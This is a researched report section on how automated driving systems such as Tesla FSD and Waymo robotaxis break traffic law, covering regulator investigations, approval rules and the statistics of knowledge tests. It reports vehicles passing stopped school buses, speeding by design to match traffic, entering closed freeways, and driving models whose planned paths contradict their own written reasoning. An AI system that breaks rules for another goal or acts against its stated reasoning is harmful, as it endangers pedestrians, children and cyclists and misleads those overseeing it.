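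DrivingBench scores progress and time on a course without signs, lights or other traffic, so it tests vehicle control, not traffic law. A model that can't get round the first corner would also fail most closed-loop tests of traffic rules, however well it answered questions about those rules.

Researchers could test whether a model's driving matches its knowledge of the law by pausing a simulation just before a stop sign, asking the model what the law requires there, and then letting it drive on. If the model answers correctly but rolls through, it needs to get better at applying what it knows to its driving. If it answers wrongly but stops, it may only be copying human drivers and could fail at signs that are rare in its training data.

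## Traffic violations by vehicles on public roads

A violation on public roads becomes known only if somebody reports it, such as a school district with cameras on its buses or a driver who complains to a regulator, whereas a simulator can record every violation. The best-documented cases involve Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is still a driver-assistance system in owners' cars.

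### The models inside these cars

None of these cases directly tests the kind of multimodal model that answered the exam questions. Waymo's cars have a Gemini-trained model that provides input to the planner, but the company hasn't said whether that model contributed to the cars' violations.

Less is known about Tesla's system. The release notes for version 12 of FSD described a single neural network, trained on video clips, that replaced hand-written code for driving on city streets. This description doesn't show whether the network can answer questions in words. A Tesla that runs a red light may have the same weakness as a model that fails a question about traffic lights, or the two failures could have different causes.

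### Red lights and lane markings

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the opening document, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. The table shows where the reports came from. Its rows overlap because some reports describe more than one kind of violation.

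| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports from the manufacturer | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane, crossing a double yellow line or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In all six crash reports about red lights, the Tesla entered the junction on red and collided with another vehicle. Four of the crashes caused injuries. In at least some incidents, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven on while the light was still red.

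A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it. It may then have misread the colour or treated a green light for another lane as its own. Multimodal models often make the latter error in picture tests. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong colour, which suggests that the car misperceived the light. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the junction's layout, or the car's map of it, may have contributed. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that junction.

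Tesla's own data could show which step failed. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent in December, the regulator asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include:

- which signals, signs and markings the system perceived, and whether it perceived them correctly
- whether they conflicted with its map data
- what movement the system planned
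- what the driver did

With this information, investigators could tell whether the car missed a light or detected it but didn't obey it. By then, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In March 2026, Electrek listed the investigation as one of three open federal investigations into FSD.

NHTSA is also examining whether drivers have enough time to prevent these violations. Drivers are legally responsible for the car, but some reported that their car moved into an opposing lane with little warning.

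### Signs and speed limits

A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on, but the public record doesn't show whether it was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. Basic Autopilot mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. It isn't designed to stop at stop signs, so if Autopilot was on, stopping was entirely up to the driver.

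More is known about how FSD handles speed limits because of a Belgian study. The road-safety group johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over three days and about 400 km in July, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The group published its results in September, and the study received wide attention in November 2026.

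johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that Full Self Driving (FSD) exceeded the limit on 55% of the tested stretches in 30 km/h zones in the Brussels region. Its average speed on those stretches was 44 km/h. The group cites World Health Organization figures showing that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. In residential areas with a 20 km/h limit, FSD drove too fast in 42% of the cases examined.

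According to Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, FSD displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the zones. In many zones, it correctly recognised the 30 km/h sign but then displayed a limit of 50, possibly because it doesn't apply zone signs properly. In Belgium, such a sign covers every street until another sign ends the zone, so software that returned to the usual urban limit of 50 after the first junction would make this mistake.

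Some of the speeding may be deliberate. Tesla explains in *Article 39*, a web page of safety data on FSD, that the system may exceed the detected limit to keep up with traffic. Like the rolling stop, speeding for this reason is a violation the developers allowed, not a misunderstanding of the rule. But matching traffic doesn't explain why the display showed the wrong limit.

FSD also did badly on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. It didn't display the correct speed limit on any of the six that johanna.be tested, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, so the supervising driver had to intervene several times. The car was otherwise cautious around cyclists and often gave way to them, so it had almost certainly detected them. It may have failed to recognise the cycle-street sign or to link it to the overtaking ban. These failures are surprising because,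 according to EVwire, Belgium's own 5,000 km test before approval was meant to cover cycle streets.

The study is small and focused on streets where speeding is especially dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists, so its percentages don't describe FSD's driving in general. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible" for correcting FSD's errors. Correcting them is harder when the car displays a limit of 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

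Speed limits that apply only at certain times also cause problems. During a 100-day trial in Australia, drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at such limits, including those in school zones, according to the University of Queensland (2026). FSD once obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school had finished. It had evidently detected the zone and identified the speed but didn't apply the hours correctly. In picture tests, multimodal models also seem to have difficulty with signs that list hours.

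Tesla's Robotaxis, which use an automated driving system, may have a similar problem. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that the vehicles speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied three videos as evidence. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to start a formal investigation (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

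### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped for buses in Austin and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

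These cars had seen the bus and had already stopped or begun to stop, so the failure was in applying the rule. Two requirements conflicted, as in DriveCombo's hardest questions, and the software put getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped. Waymo's fix reverses that order. The fault began with a wrong prediction about the bus, so a written question about school buses would probably not have revealed it.

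Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

The Austin school district counted more violations, recording 19 by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week (Community Impact, 2025). In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer complained that five of them came after Waymo had promised on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. But violations continued after that date, and the total had reached 23 by late January 2026 (Education Week, 2026), even though Waymo had tested two cars with seven school buses in a car park.

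The fix probably helped. At the earlier rate, Waymo's cars would have committed nine violations in the roughly six school weeks between the district's letter and late January, but the district recorded four. If the rate had not changed, there would be only about a 5% chance of four or fewer violations. This estimate assumes that Waymo's cars encountered school buses about as often as before.

The recalled fault probably didn't cause all the earlier violations either. Waymo found it while investigating an increase in violations, which implies that some had happened before the increase. The company dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September, but the district counted 19 violations at a rate of 1.5 a week, which means its count began in late August.

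The district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would do so. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused and said that the updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation in January 2026. It is examining a violation on 12 January along with the earlier ones and has not yet published a probable cause.

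### Construction zones and police closures

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and suspended them in May 2026, after several of its cars drove on sections closed for construction. It began restoring the service on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. A passenger in the San Francisco Bay Area wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2026) that, in one of the May incidents, the car drove through cones, swerved around large trucks at freeway speed and left the police behind. ABC7 News reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 entries into freeway construction zones.

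On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

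The car that tried to get around the patrol cars must have detected them at least as obstacles, but it apparently did not recognise that they were there to stop traffic. The cars that entered the construction closures may not have detected the cones, or may have detected them without working out which lanes were closed. Unlike a stop sign, a row of cones has no fixed meaning, because what it closes depends on where the cones stand. The cars' maps may also have still shown the roads as open.

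Under California's 2026 regulations, officials can respond to an emergency by sending companies the boundaries of an area that driverless cars must not enter, and any car already inside must leave. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes these restrictions as a response to public safety incidents. A car that receives the boundary can avoid a closed road without having to interpret cones or patrol cars, but only if someone sends the boundary in time.

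### Stopping and parking

Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, according to city records that the Washington Post reported in March 2025. The offences included obstructing traffic and stopping in prohibited areas. Waymo said that a car may stop briefly in a commercial loading zone if the alternatives are a congested main road or a place far from the passenger's destination.

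If that explanation covers most of the tickets, the cars could have read the signs correctly and still stopped illegally because another goal took priority. Human taxi and delivery drivers often stop illegally for the same reason. The total doesn't show how many tickets came from such choices and how many from misread signs or kerb markings. A model better at naming parking signs would reduce only the tickets that came from misreading.

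### What the counts leave out

The 58 incidents in NHTSA's document on FSD don't give a violation rate. If Teslas with FSD engaged met 100 million red lights during the period, the 25 reports about red lights would amount to one for every 4 million lights. If they met only a million, there would be one report for every 40,000. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove with FSD engaged. That would help, but it wouldn't give the number of red lights the cars met or the number of violations nobody reported.

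The number of recorded violations depends on how closely vehicles are monitored. Austin's school buses carry cameras, so the school district can record illegal passes that no passenger or police officer reports. No comparable system records how often robotaxis fail to give way at crosswalks. The large number of school-bus cases therefore doesn't show that Waymo's vehicles handle school buses worse than other situations, or that Waymo breaks more rules than Tesla.

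Drivers also hide some of a driver-assistance system's errors by correcting them. A driver who brakes as FSD starts to run a red light prevents the violation, and the incident may never reach a regulator. In the Australian trial, most of the errors at time-restricted speed limits would not have shown up in speeding tickets, because the drivers intervened. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel don't have this safeguard, so more of their mistakes become violations.

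The public may learn little even about fatal crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes federal records that list Autopilot or FSD as engaged but are partly redacted. A crash report may show that driver assistance was on but not whether the system missed a sign or the driver overrode it.

The companies have much better data, but outsiders can't easily check how they use it. Tesla compares crash rates with FSD on and off, accounting for road type. It acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures don't control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation. If owners use FSD mostly on easier trips, FSD will look safer than it is. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that Tesla appeared to have used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics"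 to promote FSD.

### Fewer crashes despite violations

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its record of violations. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the same Fortune article. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the analysis covers far more driving than any of the violation counts.

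The two findings are compatible because most violations don't lead to a crash. When a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus, someone is injured only if a child steps out and the car can't stop in time. Waymo says in its recall report that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child can appear from behind the bus too late for even an alert driver to brake.

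An automated driving system avoids some common causes of human crashes, such as drunkenness, falling asleep and phone use. It can therefore prevent many ordinary collisions but still misunderstand a row of cones that most human drivers would find easy.

Rare situations have little effect on an overall crash rate. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, and a fleet would have 82% fewer, or 18. If the fleet had one more crash because it illegally passed a school bus, the reduction would still be 81%, even though that fault could kill a child. A fault that has not yet caused a crash would not affect the rate.

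A car can ignore a freeway closure without hitting anything, just as it can ignore the no-entry signs in TrafficSignBench. It may still force a crew to stop work or police to chase it, but Waymo's injury figures would not include any of this.

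## What approval rules require and what a question test can add

Crash rates miss most illegal driving, so regulators who want automated vehicles to obey traffic law need other evidence. The main approval rules all deal with compliance in some way, but none includes a knowledge test like the one learner drivers take.

### Where the rules stand

| Rules | What they require or allow | Status in December 2026 |
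|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | The vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" | Law since May 2024, but the full framework is not yet in place |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | The system must comply with traffic rules within its operating limits | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The system must comply with the traffic rules of the country of operation | In force |
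| German Road Traffic Act | The vehicle must obey traffic rules by itself, and stop if it could continue only by breaking them | In force since July 2021 |
| California's rules on driverless cars | Police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance after a traffic violation | Notices possible since July 2026 |

Under the British Act, a vehicle drives "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act doesn't specify how low that risk must be. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposes ten principles for deciding which vehicles qualify. The first is that vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks.

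The department considered but left out a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British deployments are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether it should be on the road. Officials would instead judge the vehicle's behaviour in tests. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

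Britain also has the closest thing to a licence test for automated vehicles. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess human drivers, and intend to use it first for companies that want to run commercial pilots. The adapted framework corresponds to the practical driving test, not the theory test.

The UN regulation requires a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the regulation as relying more on this argument, the maker's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. A maker could include scores on traffic-law questions in its evidence, but it doesn't have to.

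The regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, because the United Nations (2026), in a notice dated 30 July 2026, gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. A parallel UN text that covers countries such as the US and China is a non-binding template, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

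The EU has its own approval rules, which apply directly in Germany. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires makers to document how they checked that the automated driving system respects traffic rules. But the makers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available data on accidents and on the performance of careful human drivers.

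German national law adds a procedure for cases where a driverless car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule. For example, if the car is stuck behind a broken-down van on a road with a solid centre line, it must put itself in a safe state and then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it.

California's notices deal with violations after they happen. A driverless car has no driver to receive a ticket, so police send the notice to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The notices could help the DMV identify rules that a company's cars repeatedly break, but only if police witness the violations.

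### Driver assistance

The standard is lower for driver assistance. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the UN body that sets international vehicle rules, requires makers to design their systems to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres the system starts. If the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only helps to carry it out and doesn't have to ensure that it is legal.

Even in the first case, the regulation states that full compliance "might not be fully achievable", because the rules are complex and vary between countries. The driver's continued involvement is meant to compensate for this. But the same document notes that drivers supervise less as a system improves, so this safeguard weakens as the remaining errors become rarer and harder to anticipate.

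Even for driver assistance, where a human is responsible, a question test could help drivers learn what to watch for. Knowing that a system often misreads signs with time limits is more useful to a driver than a general instruction to pay attention, because the driver can then check those signs.

### What an average can hide

GPT-4o averages 91.96% on DriveQA-T, above the 86% pass mark for British learners, but scores only 76.72% on questions about speed and distance limits. The average is the mean of ten question types, and GPT-4o's scores on the other nine add up to 842.88. A model with the same nine scores would need only 17.12% on limits to average 86%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so a model could pass without knowing any of the limits.

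A minimum score in each category would prevent this. The minimum should probably be higher than 86%, which allows one wrong answer in seven, because a fleet with the same software can repeat a mistake in every car. A learner who misunderstands a rule is only one driver and may soon be corrected.

Setting a minimum score for each category also makes a model more likely to fail by bad luck. Suppose a model can correctly answer 90% of all possible questions in each of six categories, and the test has 100 questions per category. Its chance of scoring below 86% is about 7% in any given category, but about 36% in at least one of the six. Regulators would need larger tests to set minimum scores fairly.

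### How many questions are enough

Even a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If a model's true error rate is *e*, its chance of answering *n* independent questions correctly in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for *e*, at 95% confidence, is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The parking scores on DriveQA-T imply a set of 101 questions. For a model that answers all of them correctly, the limit on the error rate is 2.9%, or about one parking question in 34. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, or about 4,700 questions if the model gets one wrong.

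DriveQA-T has about 4,000 test questions in 19 types, or roughly 210 per type. A perfect score on an average-sized type would show only that the model's error rate on that type is below about 1.4%.

These differences matter for a large fleet. Jian and colleagues cite more than 14 million Waymo trips in 2025. If each trip involved one decision about where to stop, an error rate of 2.9% would cause about 400,000 illegal stops a year, and a rate of one in 1,000 would cause 14,000. A wrong test answer doesn't translate directly into an illegal stop, but a 101-question test can't rule out errors that would be common on the road.

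The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of the situations the model will face. Asking about New Jersey's hydrants in 3,000 different ways would produce a lot of correct answers but test only one rule.

Testers don't need to sample the text of the law, because a test can include every provision. Jian and colleagues divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one scenario. The scenes in which those provisions apply are too varied to test in full. The researchers reduced 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios to 896 combinations of features, such as road type and markings, but each combination can still look different depending on the light, the traffic and where the car is.

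### Weighting by exposure and harm

Some rules come up at almost every junction and others only a few times a year. A breach can also be anything from a minor nuisance to a fatal mistake. A safety score should account for both:

expected harm = Σ *fᵢ* × *eᵢ* × *hᵢ*

Here *fᵢ* is how often rule *i* applies over a given distance, *eᵢ* is the share of those occasions when the car breaks it, and *hᵢ* is the average harm per breach. The following numbers are made up to show the effect.

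| Rule | Times it applies per 1,000 km | Error rate | Harm per breach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a red light | 400 | 0.1% | 100 | 40 |
| Obeying a parking sign | 100 | 5% | 1 | 5 |
| Stopping for a school bus | 0.5 | 20% | 200 | 20 |

The plain average accuracy is 91.6%. Eliminating the parking errors would raise it by 1.7 points and remove 8% of the expected harm, while eliminating the red-light errors would raise it by 0.03 points and remove 62%. A developer who set priorities by the plain average would therefore fix the red-light errors last.

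Accuracy on questions can't simply replace *eᵢ* in this formula, because a car may break a rule even if its model answers questions about that rule correctly, or obey the rule even if the model answers them incorrectly. The weights can still help set the number of questions and the minimum score for each category.

Companies could estimate exposure from their driving logs and harm from accident records, but the estimates would be poor for rare events. They also depend on the place, since American school-bus rules, for example, don't matter in London. Under the tenth British principle, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable locations and circumstances.

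A single weighted total can hide problems too. It might improve because car passengers are safer even though cyclists are in more danger. Under the sixth British principle, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, so results need to be broken down by group as well as by category. Weighting by harm alone also gives little importance to violations that mostly cause disruption, such as blocking a junction.

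### Design choices that category results can inform

If a model does badly in one category, its developer may find it easier to avoid the weakness or fix it outside the model than to retrain the model.

One option is to restrict where and when the system drives. The EU regulation requires makers to define operating limits, including the area, time of day and weather, and requires the car to recognise these limits and stop when it reaches them. A company whose model misreads signs with hours on them could keep its cars out of school zones at the start and end of the school day. This would make the service less useful, and Waymo refused a similar request from Austin's school district. Restrictions also can't rule out situations that can arise on any street in the service area, such as a traffic light failing or a police officer directing traffic.

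Fixed rules can go into ordinary code outside the model. A lookup table can reliably store exact figures that models often get wrong, such as distances from hydrants and default speed limits. In TrafficSignBench, hand-written constraints also greatly improved one planner's compliance.

But writing the code takes a lot of expert work, and Jian and colleagues note that such rule bases are costly to maintain as the law changes. Many rules also depend on circumstances that are hard to list. The Highway Code program by Dagda and colleagues checks priority in only three kinds of situation: pedestrians at a road the car is turning into or out of, zebra and parallel crossings, and light-controlled crossings when the car has a red light. The program also works only if the car detects the pedestrians.

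A database of local rules that experts check in advance would make it easier to operate in many places. Jian and colleagues built a database of this kind from map data for nine robotaxi regions in the US and China.

Matching laws to scenes is the hard part. In the main test, a small language model had to choose the scenario tags, such as "T-intersection", that each Chinese provision applied to. The table shows how many of the correct tags it found and how many of its chosen tags were correct.

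| Method | Correct tags found | Chosen tags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain retrieval | 92.5% | 39.7% |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 76.3% |

The model alone attached rules to far too many situations. For example, it often matched provisions that mention traffic lights to junctions, even when the provisions didn't specify a junction. The new method is much better, but about a quarter of its chosen tags are still wrong, so experts would have to correct the matches before a car used them. Care is also needed because, in the GeoDrive-Bench experiments, a wrong rule in the prompt was slightly worse than no rule.

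Separate question tests for each country could help check such a database. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a UN proposal for makers of automated lane-keeping systems to summarise their traffic-rule assessment for every territory where their systems can operate. These summaries could easily include scores from local question tests.

The last option is for the car to stop or ask a human when it is unsure which rule applies. German law requires something similar when the only way forward is illegal. The EU regulation lets a remote operator confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car has proposed, but the operator may not drive the car.

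Stopping can also be dangerous. Jian and colleagues mention a Baidu robotaxi that stopped inside a junction and caused long queues, and a Waymo that reportedly blocked a road and hindered emergency crews. Human supervisors cost money and may all be busy at once, for example when a power cut disables a district's traffic lights.

This option works only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Tests such as DriveQA can't show this from accuracy alone, because they require an answer to every question and count a lucky guess the same as a confident answer. A better test would let the model decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and declining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering only if

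*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Testers could set *k* higher for red lights than for parking signs. The results would show whether the model declines to answer the questions it would otherwise get wrong, or declines so often that a car relying on it would keep stopping.

### Judging only conduct

There is a strong case for ignoring question scores and judging only how a vehicle drives. Traffic law regulates what a vehicle does, and a car that always stops at red lights is obeying the law whether or not it can explain why. Some planners, including those in TrafficSignBench, don't process language, so a compulsory question test would exclude them for no good reason. The driving models that plan paths that contradict their own written reasoning could pass a question test and still drive illegally. Companies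 would also train their models for any official test, which would make a pass less informative.

China has developed a detailed method for testing whether automated vehicles follow traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes 398 criteria for 12 driving tasks, which testers check in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. Officials are using the findings in a pilot project for Level 3 vehicles.

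However, conduct tests have the same sample-size problem as question tests. Showing a violation rate below one in 1,000 for each of the 398 criteria would take about 1.2 million runs without a violation. So many runs are feasible only in simulation, where the results depend on how realistic the signs, road users and sensors are. A question costs far less than a test drive and can cover rules that might not come up in months of driving. It can also help explain a failure. If a car runs a stop sign and its model gives the wrong rule for that sign, engineers know to check the model's training and the information it was given.

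The argument for judging a vehicle by how it drives is convincing for the final approval decision. A good question score shouldn't excuse a violation or reduce the amount of road testing. A low score matters if the car depends on the model's answers, for example to look up local rules or interpret a parking sign. In that case, the developer should fix the weakness or design around it before testing on public roads, and testers should include more scenes from the category the model answered poorly.
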